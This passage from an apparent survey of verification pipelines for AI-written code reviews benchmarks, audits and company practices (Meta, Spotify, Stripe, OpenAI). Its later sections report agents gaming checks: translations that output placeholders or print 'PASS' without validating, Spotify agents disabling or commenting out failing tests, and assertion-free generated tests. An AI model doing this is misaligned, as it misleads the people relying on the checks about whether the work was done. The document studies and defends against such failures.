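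In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote a test for each constraint instead of relying on a model's verdict. They also started from code review comments, but moved each requirement to similar code in another project and planted a bug there. In one task, which involves saving a table that contains an unsupported type of number, the functional test requires an error and the constraint test requires the error message to name the type. The researchers kept a task only if one natural repair passed the functional test but failed the constraint test, and another repair passed both.

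The benchmark has 303 such tasks from 75 Python projects. He and colleagues ran each model twice, once with only the issue and once with the constraint also written out.

| Model | Passed the functional tests (without → with constraint) | Of those, also obeyed the constraint | Share of all tasks that passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% → 74.9% | 54.6% → 70.5% | 41.3% → 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% → 61.7% | 50.7% → 64.2% | 36.3% → 39.6% |
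| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% → 66.7% | 54.2% → 64.4% | 38.0% → 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% → 9.2% | 20.8% → 46.4% | 3.3% → 4.3% |

Agents that were given the architecture rule still broke it in 221 of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests (34%). When agents were not given the rule, the share was about 49%. Ordinary changes will break such rules less often, because every task in the benchmark had to have a natural bug fix that broke the rule.

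SWE-Gate can test its constraints, so a team could close the gap in those cases by adding similar tests to its own suite. C's fault still needs a check of the code's structure.

In both benchmarks, most models also produced working code less often when given the rules. In SWE-Gate, functional success fell for all four models, although the drop for GPT-5.5 was tiny and each figure comes from a single run per task. Yu and colleagues gave agents the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their patches. Violations fell by up to 6.35 percentage points but stayed above 30%, and the test pass rate fell for every model except GPT-5.

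### More requirements, more failed tests

Dente and colleagues studied this drawback directly. They had agents build the same web service, a blogging platform with 19 endpoints (addresses that accept requests), in one of eight web frameworks. The simplest version of the task let the agents choose the structure. Harder versions added up to three requirements: a four-layer architecture, a particular database, and a particular object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that lets code work with database rows as objects. Every version used the same tests.

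Eight combinations of model and agent software passed more than half of the test assertions on the simplest version. With all three requirements, their average pass rate fell by 30 percentage points, or about 40% of the original rate. The drops ranged from 13.6 to 45.5 points.

The researchers also compared pairs of tasks that differed in only one requirement.

| Added requirement | Average change in assertions passed (percentage points, ± standard error) |
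|---|---|
| Four-layer architecture | −9.1 ± 1.6 |
| SQLite database | −14.3 ± 2.5 |
| PostgreSQL database | −19.3 ± 2.5 |
| SQLAlchemy (ORM for Python) | −1.5 ± 2.1 |
| Sequelize (ORM for JavaScript) | −0.6 ± 2.2 |

So the layers account for a much smaller loss than the headline figure. Requiring a database changes more than the structure, because the agent also has to write working queries and set up the tables. Faulty queries and database errors together caused almost half of the logic errors the researchers classified for Qwen3-Coder-Next, one of the models tested.

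The effect of layering varied a lot between models. For MiniMax-M2.5, adding only the layered architecture raised the pass rate from 88.6% to 92.5% with one agent program and from 95.6% to 97.0% with another. GPT-5.2's pass rate fell from 78.2% to 49.3% on the same tasks.

At most 0.7% of the runs that passed the tests under a structural requirement failed the study's structural checks. But the layer check reports an import only if a lower layer imports from a higher one. Candidate C would pass because its handler imports from the database below it, even though the study's prompt told agents to reach stored data only through the services. The true violation rate could therefore be much higher.

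Newer models may lose less performance as requirements accumulate. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gave 15 models increasing numbers of constraints and fitted a curve to each model's compliance. Each extra constraint lowered the compliance rate by about 2% of its current value for Claude 4.7 and about 28% for a DeepSeek model. However, the study measured whether models obeyed the constraints, not whether their code worked.

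### Executable rules and written rules

The agents in *Constraint Decay* received their rules as text, and the structural checks ran only on the finished code. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSpec*, tested whether checks that run during the work help more than text does. Their system first has a model plan how a new feature should run through the existing code, from its entry point to its visible result. It then turns this plan into two sets of checks:

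- **Architecture checks** verify that each planned function or class exists, that the planned links between them are in place, and that data passes along them.
- **Behaviour checks** run the code and test its outputs, edge cases and changes of state.

The agent edits the code until every check passes or its budget runs out. Most of these architecture checks require a link, whereas the shop's import rule forbids one. An equivalent rule for the shop would require the refund handler to call the refund service.

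On tasks with instructions of 3,000 to 5,000 words, executable checks raised the average share of tests passed to 71.8%, compared with 43.8% when the agent received the same kind of plan as text. On shorter instructions, the two versions did about equally well. The full set contained just 30 tasks, and the full system completely solved only 9 of them.

To measure the contribution of each part, Wang and colleagues removed them in turn on the same 30 tasks.

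| Version | Tests passed | Tasks solved completely |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of check | 70.7% | 9 |
| No architecture checks | 66.6% | 7 |
| No behaviour checks | 64.0% | 6 |
| Neither | 62.6% | 7 |

The architecture checks seem to add about 4 points, but each score is uncertain by 5 to 6 points, by the paper's estimate. The evidence for the whole system is somewhat stronger. On the full set of 200 tasks, the system passed 49.9% of the tests, compared with 46.1% for the best competing agent, which planned in text.

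A model writes the architecture checks from its own plan, so any misreading of the task in that plan can carry over to the checks. Generated tests have the same problem. A rule that a developer writes for the whole codebase avoids it.

*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) varied how the rules were written but kept the rules themselves the same. Six models each built a small task-management program three times from each of five versions of one specification, for 90 runs. The versions included plain prose, diagrams, and TypeScript interfaces with import rules in the style of ArchUnit, a tool that runs architecture rules as automated tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each program from 1 to 10.

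For Sonnet itself, the best and worst formats differed by only 0.17 points in average score. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5 and ranged from 0.83 to 2.42 for the four weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest, implemented 33% of the required routes from prose and all of them from the TypeScript version.

Canedo concludes that structured specifications help weaker models most, but the pattern is less regular than that. GPT-5-mini was slightly less sensitive to format than GPT-5, and the largest gap came from Gemini 2.5 Pro doing unusually badly with the TypeScript version. Three runs per combination are also very few, given that Sonnet's individual runs scored from 7.25 to 9.50.

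The scores should be read with some caution. The judge's rating for obeying the constraints correlated only weakly (0.21) with the results of automatic checks, which included an analysis of the imports. Canedo treats the two as complementary because each found violations that the other missed. The import analysis is better evidence of whether a forbidden import exists.

These three studies can seem to disagree about whether architecture rules help, but they compare different things.

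| Study | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Dente and colleagues | The number of requirements | The service to build and its tests |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether the plan was text or executable checks | The tasks and the planning method |
| Canedo | The format of the specification | The requirements |

An extra requirement can make a task harder, even though checking that requirement can make it easier to meet. If a team needs layered code, the agent faces any added difficulty whether or not the team enforces the rule. The team still has to decide whether to check the rule as well as state it, and only *CodeSpec* tests something close to that choice.

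### Turning instruction files into checks

Many projects state their rules for agents in a text file, often called `AGENTS.md`. Agents don't always follow it, so Sharma's tool, ContextCov, converts these instructions into checks. A model first rewrites each instruction so it makes sense on its own. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. The tool then sorts the rules by how it can enforce them.

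| Kind of rule | Example | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Never run `npm run compile` | A wrapper intercepts the command and blocks it |
| Code style | Prefer `async`/`await` to `then` | A search of the parsed code |
| Checkable architecture | Files under `workbench/` must be in one of four subdirectories | A search of the dependency graph |
| Other architecture | Don't use another component's storage keys | An LLM judge |

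The last example comes from the instructions for Visual Studio Code, a code editor, and resembles the shared-table problem. Two components that use the same storage key depend on each other without any import between them. The LLM judge can only warn, because Sharma expects it to raise false alarms. By design, the other checks apply vague rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers throughout the project. This causes some false rejects, which developers can fix by rewriting the instruction.

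Sharma tested the tool on 300 issues from 12 Python projects, with GPT-5.2 as the coding model. The projects had no instruction files, so a model wrote them from existing documentation and settings. One group of runs received only the instruction file. A second group also received comments from a critic, Claude Opus 4.5, and a third received the results of ContextCov's checks. The last two groups had up to five rounds of feedback.

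| Feedback | Final patches with no violations | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| LLM critic | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The first column favours ContextCov because it counts violations using ContextCov's own checks, and only ContextCov's agent had seen the results of those checks. The LLM critic found no problems in 30.1% of the final patches from ContextCov, barely more than the 29.2% for patches written without feedback. The checks also make mistakes. Human annotators confirmed only 83% of a sample of violations that the checks had reported in the projects' existing code.

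The second column is more convincing because its results come from the benchmark's independent tests. The agent with ContextCov resolved 22 issues that the agent without feedback did not, and failed on 9 that the agent without feedback resolved. A difference that large would be unlikely by chance ($p = 0.031$). It at least suggests that enforcing project rules doesn't have to reduce functional success, whereas stating them did reduce it for most models in SWE-Gate. The rules covered commands and style as well as architecture, so the result is weak evidence about import boundaries in particular.

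### Models as judges of design decisions

Some architecture rules exist only as prose. Teams often record a major choice, such as which database to use and why, in a short document called an architectural decision record. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could detect code that departs from these decisions, using 980 records from 109 open-source projects.

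For each decision, a search retrieved the five pieces of code whose text seemed most relevant. A 7.6-billion-parameter model then answered that the code complied, that it did not comply, or that code alone could not settle the question. Three other small models reviewed its answer and reasoning, and human experts checked a sample.

The best models were more than 90% accurate on that sample. They did well on decisions directly visible in code and worse on those that depend on deployment settings or knowledge within the organisation. Larger models might reason better about the same material, but they would still lack information that isn't in the repository.

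The procedure also makes some false rejects likely. Under its instructions, the model had to answer "not compliant" if the retrieved code showed no trace of the decision. If the search missed the relevant file, the model could report a violation in a project that had followed the decision. An import-boundary check avoids this problem because it reads every file, but it can enforce only decisions that a team can express as permitted and forbidden imports.

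## Audits of code that passed the whole pipeline

Most of the experiments so far tested one kind of check at a time. An audit re-examines code that the checks have already accepted, using a stronger check such as a proof, an attack or a review by an experienced maintainer. The audit can also miss faults and raise false alarms, so its results need careful interpretation.

### Faults between files

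A change can look correct in every file it touches and still fail because the files are inconsistent with each other. In *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) searched for such faults in web code. They took 60 tasks from the history of ten open-source projects and had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write code for them, varying how much of the project the prompt included. Their detectors reported 67 faults in 42 of the 336 generations.

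The researchers also ran ordinary checks on the same code. A strict type checker found 2 of the 67 faults. Tests, the security scanners Bandit and Semgrep, and a set of text patterns found none.

| Fault | Found by the detectors | Also found by the type checker |
|---|---|---|
| Missing return value, file or data field | 29 | 2 |
| Two files that disagree about how they connect | 18 | 0 |
| Undeclared environment variable | 12 | 0 |
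| Package that doesn't exist or that the project doesn't list | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong call to one of the project's own functions | 3 | 0 |
| Name that leads nowhere | 2 | 0 |

An environment variable is a setting that a program reads from the machine it runs on. Suppose the shop's refund service emails a receipt and gets the mail password with `os.environ["MAIL_KEY"]`. If the machine has no such variable, Python stops with an error. The parser and the type checker accept the line because its syntax is valid and it would return text. A test that replaces the mail service with a stand-in never runs that line.

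The detector collects every access that has no protection against a missing variable, such as a default value or an error handler. It then searches the project's settings files for each variable's name and reports the ones it can't find. Some reports could be false alarms, because teams often set passwords on the hosting platform instead of in the code. The program fails only if the variable is missing from the platform too.

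A second detector compares field names across files. For each call from one file to another, it collects the fields that the called function provides, $P$, and the fields that the caller reads, $R$, and reports everything in $R \setminus P$. For example, if the refund service returns a dictionary with the field `refunded_cents` and the handler reads `refund_cents`, the detector reports `refund_cents`. Mypy misses this error because the type of an ordinary dictionary doesn't record its keys. It would catch the error if the service returned a class with declared fields, so the shop could catch such errors without a new tool.

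The 18 disagreements between files also include other faults, such as a login check that the project registers but never connects to its pages, and the paper doesn't count field-name faults separately. All 18 came from GPT-4o, while 22 of the 29 faults in the table's first row came from Claude, so a detector that is useful for one model may find little in another's code.

Giving the models more of the project didn't reduce the number of faults. The models produced 8 faults in 96 generations when the prompt contained only the task, and 24 in 72 when it also contained ten retrieved files. The kind of task mattered more. Tasks that cut across settings, data formats and request handling produced about 45 faults per 100 generations, compared with 13 to 16 for simpler tasks.

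### How far to trust the 97%

The paper's main result is that 97% of the faults (65 of 67) got past every ordinary check. But the researchers found all 67 with their own detectors, most of which they built for problems that existing tools don't cover. A fault that the type checker caught and the detectors missed would not appear in the total. The 97% therefore shows that the detectors add something to an ordinary pipeline, but it isn't that pipeline's false-accept rate.

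The researchers confirmed 20 of the 67 faults by hand. For the two largest groups, they instead repeatedly refined the detectors to remove patterns of false alarms. The zero for tests is also weak evidence, because they evaluated the code before building the projects' environments, and it isn't clear how many tests could run properly without those environments. Both models date from 2024.

Mothukuri and Parizi also ran the detectors on 43 public repositories that AI tools had largely written, and got 1,152 findings in 35 of them. This number is probably inflated, because the missing-package detector doesn't allow for Python import names that differ from package names and can wrongly report `import yaml`. Each mistake can then produce more findings, because other detectors use the list of missing packages to report bad names and bad calls. Missing packages, bad names and bad calls account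 for 713 of the 1,152 findings (62%). Code could also enter these repositories without passing any checks, so the findings are weak evidence of how reliable an "accept" is.

The detectors are fast, with a median time of 47 milliseconds per file. But until someone measures how often they wrongly reject code, they are better suited to giving warnings than to blocking code.

### Programs that run and report no error

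Running the code catches many faults that static checks can't, but only if the pipeline checks what the program computed. In *More with Less*, Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026) had three open models translate 30 scientific programs between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, three ways of writing code that runs many calculations at once. They used a new translation system and an older one called LASSI. The pipeline accepted a translation if it compiled, ran to the end without an error code, and printed no word such as "FAIL".

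Of 999 translations, 700 passed. The researchers then had an LLM judge compare the original program with the translation's output. The judge rejected 117 of the 700 (17%) and accepted none of the 299 that had failed.

| What the judge found | Translations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder instead of the real computation | 31 | The program filled its output with zeros |
| Wrong numbers | 28 | Colour values in an image were off by up to 255 |
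| Missing validation | 25 | The program printed "PASS" without comparing anything |
| Wrong parameter | 12 | The code always used 0.3 when the test supplied 0.001 |
| Error in indexing or memory | 9 | The program ignored one dimension of its data |
| Wrong random-number seeds | 4 | Each thread had one seed when each element needed its own |
| Main computation never ran | 2 | The reported running time was not a number |
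| Other | 6 | |

The judge rejected between 9% (Kimi K2.7 Code in the new system) and 29% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash in LASSI) of the translations that the pipeline had accepted. For all three models, this share was higher in LASSI, where fewer translations passed. The formula for the worth of an "accept" predicts this pattern, since an accept from the same check is less reliable when a smaller share of the candidates is correct.

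The judge was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had also written about a third of the translations. It rejected 24% of its own accepted translations and 13% of the others, so there is no sign that it favoured its own work. But it was told to fail any output it couldn't verify, so some of the 117 translations it rejected may be correct. The count is therefore less certain than the general finding that empty and unchecked programs passed the pipeline.

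Translation is one of the few tasks where a trusted version of the program already exists. A pipeline could run both versions on the same input and compare the numbers they compute itself, without relying on what the translation prints. This check would probably catch most of the faults in the table.

### A proof covers only the rules someone wrote

A proof can cover every input in a given range, while a test covers only one. *From Language Models to Control Policies* added proofs to an audit of 174 model-written programs that control a steel-rolling mill. The mill flattens a hot slab in repeated passes. Before each pass, the program chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll.

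| Layer | Result for the 174 programs |
|---|---|
| 29 static checks | 45% had a division with no protection against dividing by zero |
| Interval analysis, which works out the range of each output | Could not confirm that the reduction stayed within bounds for 55% |
| 11 written requirements | Supplied the rules for the next two layers |
| Z3, a program that proves a rule or finds an input that breaks it | Proved three safety rules for all 174, and found two programs that broke a rule about speed |
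| Tests on 207 inputs | 13 programs broke the rule that a thicker slab needs a larger reduction, and 92 never adjusted their speed |

None of these findings counted as an error, so all 174 programs passed. Under the three safety rules, a program must never roll the slab thinner than the target, exceed the limit for one pass, or specify a negative reduction.

The best program passed all 207 test inputs but breaks the rule about thicker slabs. With a target of 5 mm, it takes 2.0 mm off a 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm off a 7.05 mm slab. It is supposed to reach the target in one pass whenever the mill allows a large enough reduction. Reductions come in steps of 0.1 mm, so the largest one available for the thicker slab is 2.0 mm. That is less than the 2.05 mm needed, so the program switches to a different formula. The tests never compared the two cases, probably because a random thickness almost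 never falls exactly on a tenth of a millimetre.

The mill ignores any request below 1 mm, so this fault can stop the work. In one simulation with a 2 mm target, the slab was 5.400015 mm thick when the program requested a reduction of 0.5 mm. The mill did nothing, and the program repeated the request until the simulation ended. The program failed to finish 5 of 42 jobs outside its usual conditions. The range covered by the proofs excludes a 2 mm target but includes the 7.05 mm slab, where the request is also too small.

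These cases broke no safety rule, because an idle mill cannot roll a slab too thin, and the requirements did not say that the program must make progress. The safety rules also covered only the requested reduction, not the strain on the machine. In 81 ordinary jobs, the best program exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 times for a simple controller that the researchers wrote by hand.

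The audit tool had faults too. It "proved" the rule about thicker slabs for 63 programs, including the best one, because it kept an out-of-date value for code it couldn't translate. For another rule, it compared a formula with itself and so "proved" the rule for all 174 programs. After this was corrected, it could prove that rule for only 98. Other bugs made 22 programs appear to break rules they obeyed. An easy way to find some of these errors would be to run each check on a few programs with known faults first.

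### Proofs with nothing to prove

People wrote the rules for the steel mill. If a model writes both the code and the rule, the proof may establish very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, studied this with Dafny, a programming language whose verifier proves that code meets the conditions written alongside it. An `ensures` clause states what must be true of the result. The shop's refund function might begin like this:

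```
method Refund(paid: int, percent: int) returns (amount: int)
  requires paid >= 0 && 0 <= percent <= 100
  ensures amount <= paid
```

Candidate E's calculation satisfies this clause because no single refund exceeds the payment. A function that always returns 0 also satisfies it. To rule out E, the clause would have to count earlier refunds, as in `refunded + amount <= paid`. Without any `ensures` clause, Dafny still checks things such as whether the function stops, but proves nothing about the amount.

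The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes Dafny code and converts it to Python.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that the verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any `ensures` clause | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs whose clause refers to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
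| All programs that passed the tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

The second row is stronger evidence than the third, which the paper emphasises. A clause can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification, but about nine in ten "verified" programs had no `ensures` clause to specify their result. The model probably copied this from the system's example prompt, which had none either. Most of the HumanEval programs did work, but the proof wasn't the reason to believe it. On LiveCodeBench, where the problems are harder, the verifier accepted 92.2% of the programs, but only 55.2% passed the tests.

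Vempaty and colleagues' system requires a clause that refers to a separate specification, and also runs the examples in the problem description. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on a Rust version of MBPP, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on a set of contest problems. These failures could have come from weak specifications, the conversion from Dafny to Rust, or the tests themselves.

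The researchers then checked the specifications of the 1,316 contest programs that had passed both the verifier and the hidden tests. One check turns the `ensures` clause into a small program and tests whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Only 535 programs (41%) passed every check. The others had working code and valid proofs, so their specifications were probably too weak or otherwise wrong.

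A proof therefore moves the problem from the code to the specification. That can still help a reviewer, since the refund function's `ensures` clause is one line long, and someone who knows the shop's rules could see that it ignores earlier refunds.

### Attacking code that works

Working code can also be insecure. Suppose the refund handler takes a payment number from the customer and refunds the right amount, so it passes every test of the amount, but it never checks whose payment it is. An exploit test logs in as one customer, requests a refund of another customer's payment, and fails the code if the request succeeds.

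BaxBench, one of several security benchmarks that Mothukuri and Parizi mention, runs attacks against server programs written by models. Attacks are useful here because static analysers can miss nearly all of the programs that work but are insecure, as *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* found on one benchmark.

The Patchwork study tried a static alternative, which looks for pages that lack a login check when at least 90% of similar pages have one. It found none in the 336 generations or the 43 repositories. This isn't evidence that the code was secure, because the detector needs at least four similar pages to compare, and many of the projects applied one login check to the whole site, which leaves no differences to find.

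Like any other test, an exploit test covers only what someone thought to try.

### Would a maintainer accept it?

Maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, can judge things that no automatic check covers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared maintainers' verdicts with test results in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

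Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. The adjusted scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than the models' test scores. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

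Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code. These patches are false accepts by the tests in the usual sense. Maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the result doesn't mean that half of the patches were faulty. The mix of reasons differed between models, and GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Anthropic models.

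The tests rarely rejected valid fixes. METR had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one issue.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which a human developer normally would, but it also favored them because the maintainers ignored missing tests. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The results may not hold for current models or larger changes, since the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average.

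FrontierCode, a newer benchmark, tries to build maintainers' standards into the score. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers defined what they would merge, and the benchmark's false positive rate is 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier benchmark. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a submission gets zero if it fails any "blocker" criterion, and otherwise earns points on a weighted list. A model's score is therefore not the share of its patches that maintainers would merge.

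Maintainers also accept changes that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that coding agents had written to make software faster and that projects had merged. Nine brought no significant improvement or made the program slower. Nearly half changed what the program did on inputs that their tests didn't cover.

In most cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the change had helped. Reading code is a poor way to judge its speed. A measurement that the maintainer can repeat on the old and new versions would be much better evidence.

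### Code that satisfies the check but not the task

Some of the accepted code in these audits passed the check without doing what it was supposed to do. In the study by Shen and colleagues, 56 of the 700 accepted translations (8%) contained a placeholder or lacked the validation step. The study doesn't show whether the models were trying to get past the check or had left out a difficult part, but the code is equally useless to the user either way.

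This was easy partly because the check relied on messages from the program itself, and the model was rewriting the part of the program that produced them. It was also easy because the system prompted the model for repairs, up to nine times, until the check accepted the result. On the hardest kind of translation, the share accepted rose from at most 12.5% at the first attempt to between 58% and 79% after the repairs. Many of those repairs were real improvements, but a loop like this also stops at an empty version if the check accepts it.

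A gate that blocks such code keeps it out of the product, but the attempt may stay in a history that other agents read. A team should probably remove it so that those agents don't copy it.

Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, make it harder to pass by fitting code to the tests. Among Vempaty and colleagues' verified programs, 11–15% failed held-out tests after passing the visible examples. In *FeatureArc*, held-out tests also exposed faults that the agents' own tests had missed. A held-out test gradually loses this advantage if the pipeline sends its error messages back to the agent, because the agent can then adjust its code to the test. It is safer to use some tests for repair and keep others for the final decision.

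The agent also shouldn't be able to change the checks. The missing validation steps in the translation study are indirect evidence for this, since the model could edit the code meant to verify its work. A team can store the tests, rules and tool settings outside the agent's reach and run the checks on the CI servers. Neither precaution makes up for a weak test. The SWE-bench tests run after the agent has finished, and METR's maintainers still rejected many of the patches that passed.

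### Which layer catches which fault

The table combines the five refund functions with the faults from these audits. Most entries are inferred from the information each check uses, because few studies have run every layer on the same code. The entries assume ordinary settings.

| Fault | Parser | Linter | Type checker | Import rule | Tests | Other checks that can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
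| Missing bracket (A) | yes | not run | not run | not run | not run | None needed |
| Invented package (B) | no | yes | yes, unless a setting hides it | no | if they load the file | Registry lookup, list of approved packages |
| Forbidden import (C) | no | no | no | yes | no | Maintainer's review |
| Wrong rounding (D) | no | no | no | no | if an input has half a cent | Proof with the right condition |
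| Misread requirement (E) | no | no | no | no | if the expected output comes from a correct reading | Review by someone who knows the requirement |
| Undeclared environment variable | no | no | no | no | if they use the real settings | Comparison with the settings files |
| Mismatched field names | no | no | if the data has declared fields | no | if one test runs both files | Comparison of fields across files |
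| Placeholder instead of a computation | no | no | no | no | if they compare results with a trusted version | LLM judge |
| Program that stops making progress | no | no | no | no | if an input triggers it | Proof, if a rule requires progress |
| Missing permission check | no | rarely | no | no | if they try a forbidden request | Exploit test |
| Change that doesn't speed up the program | no | no | no | no | if they measure time on old and new code | Repeatable measurement |
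| Poor fit with the project's conventions | no | partly | no | partly | rarely | Maintainer's review |

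## Reports from companies and studies of public repositories

Companies and open-source projects run verifier pipelines every day, on far more code than any audit covers. Their records mostly show what the checks rejected and what people merged, but rarely how much of the merged code was faulty.

### Meta: discarding generated tests

*Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes TestGen-LLM, a tool Meta built in 2023 that adds generated tests to existing test classes (files of related tests) in its Android apps. The tool applies a series of filters. A new test must build, then pass on all five runs, and then cover at least one line that no existing test covers. An engineer reviews the tests that remain.

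TestGen-LLM discards any test that fails a filter and doesn't try to repair it. A failing test may have found a real bug, but a wrong expected output is more likely, and the tool can't distinguish the two. If the shop's code contained candidate E, the refund function that ignores earlier refunds, the tool would discard a correct test that checks that the second 60% refund fails. The tests it keeps are therefore only regression tests.

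In a trial on 86 test classes, 75% gained at least one new test that built, 57% gained one that also passed reliably, and 25% gained one that also added coverage. The paper's abstract gives these figures as shares of tests, but a much smaller share of individual tests survived. When Meta used the tool in late 2023, 1,321 of 32,531 attempts (4%) passed every filter. The low pass rate matters little here, because the tool can replace a wrongly discarded test by trying again.

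Engineers accepted 73% of the tool's improvements overall. When Meta sent 280 of them to Facebook engineers without any preparation, the engineers accepted 144, rejected or abandoned 64 and never reviewed 61, and Meta withdrew the other 11. The engineers therefore accepted 69% of the tests they reviewed and 51% of all those sent.

At least two of the tests that engineers rejected contained no assertion. In one, the model had left a comment that someone should add an assertion later. A test like this passes all the filters because it runs new lines of code and never compares a result with anything. A simple static check for missing assertions would have caught both.

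### Spotify: an LLM judge after the tests

Spotify already had a system for making the same simple change across many programs. Its *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that the company has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes, most with no human involved. Spotify later added a coding agent for harder changes. By November 2025 the agent had produced over 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes that others can review before a merge), according to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025).

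Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, from December 2025, describes how the company checked the agent's work:

1. The agent edits the code and can call a verification tool at any time. The tool chooses verifiers that suit the project, so a file named `pom.xml` activates the one for Maven, a Java build tool.
2. The verifiers format, build and test the code. Many of them return only the most relevant error messages, which leaves more of the model's input free for the task.
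3. Before opening a pull request, the system runs every relevant verifier. If one fails, it opens no pull request and shows the user an error.
4. Once the other verifiers had finished, an LLM judge compared the change with the original prompt.
5. The project's CI checks run on the pull request.

The judge vetoed about a quarter of several thousand sessions, and the agent resolved the veto in half of those. The judge most often vetoed a session because the agent had gone beyond its instructions, for example by refactoring other code or disabling a flaky test. Builds and tests are poor at catching this, and disabling a test makes the test run more likely to pass. InfoQ (2026) also reports that Spotify's agents commented out failing tests to get a build to pass.

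Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so nobody knows how many of its vetoes were correct. A recovery shows only that the judge approved a later version, which may not have been better.

Spotify's reason for blocking is that it would rather have a false reject than a false accept. It considers it a minor annoyance if the agent produces no pull request, although someone may then have to make the change by hand. A pull request that fails CI is worse because an engineer has to decide whether to rescue half-finished work. The most serious failure is a faulty change that passes CI, because reviewers can easily miss it when the agent is changing thousands of programs.

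### Stripe: one repair, then a person

Stripe, a payments company, merges more than 1,300 pull requests a week that its agents wrote without any human-written code. Both parts of its 2026 article on these agents describe the process, with the overall route in Stripe's *Minions* and the implementation in the second part of Stripe's *Minions*:

1. The agent works on an isolated machine with no access to real customer data.
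2. A program runs selected linters, and the agent loops on them until the code is ready to push to the CI servers. The lint step on each push takes less than five seconds.
3. CI runs the tests that are relevant to the change and automatically applies any fixes that come with them.
4. If failures remain, the agent gets one chance to repair the code and push it again.
5. After the second CI run, the change goes to the engineer who requested it. If the code looks good, that engineer asks a colleague to review it.

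The linters run first because a lint error would fail in CI anyway, and finding it locally avoids a slow CI round. Stripe limits the number of CI rounds because each one uses tokens, compute and time, and it expects diminishing returns from additional rounds.

Whether the limit saves money depends on that expectation. If every repair had the same chance $p$ of success, however many had already failed, each fixed change would take $1/p$ repair rounds on average, and stopping early would save nothing per fixed change. Stopping early saves money only if the changes that still fail are harder to fix. This is plausible, but Stripe gives no figures for it. A limit also gives the agent fewer chances to find a version that passes the tests without doing the task.

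Step 3 runs only a small part of the full test set. Stripe has about 100,000 files of Ruby tests, which would take four months to run one after another. A small library records every file that each test opens, and the system reruns the test when a change alters one of those files. This also works for settings files and templates, which an import graph would miss. An average build runs about 5% of the Ruby tests, and at least half of all builds run less than 0.5%.

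Skipping tests can also cause false accepts. For example, a test might list the files in a folder without opening them. Adding a file could then change the test's result, but the record wouldn't link that file to the test. Stripe always runs a small group of tests it knows to be like this, along with any test that failed before. It says that test selection doesn't reduce safety, but doesn't report how many faults the skipped tests would have caught. Running every test on a random sample of builds would give an estimate.

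### OpenAI: strict layers but few blocking gates

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product in five months without writing any code by hand. The company's coding agent, Codex, wrote about a million lines, and the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests.

An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the code and reviews it. Codex then requests reviews from other agents and keeps revising until they all approve. People may review the change but don't have to, and the agents often merge their own pull requests.

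The team is much stricter about structure. Each part of the product has a fixed order of layers (types, configuration, repository, service, runtime and user interface), and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Shared services such as login and logging are reached through a single interface. Custom linters and structural tests enforce these rules, and other lint rules check naming, logging and file size.

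The lint messages also give the agent instructions for repairing the code when it needs them, as the suggested message for candidate C did by naming the refund service.

By contrast, the team's attempt to put all its guidance into one large instruction file failed. The file took up space that the task and the code needed, went out of date, and was hard to check automatically. The team now keeps a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents. When a written rule isn't enough, the team turns it into a check. Lopopolo doesn't measure how much the repair instructions help, so the only evidence for them is the team's experience.

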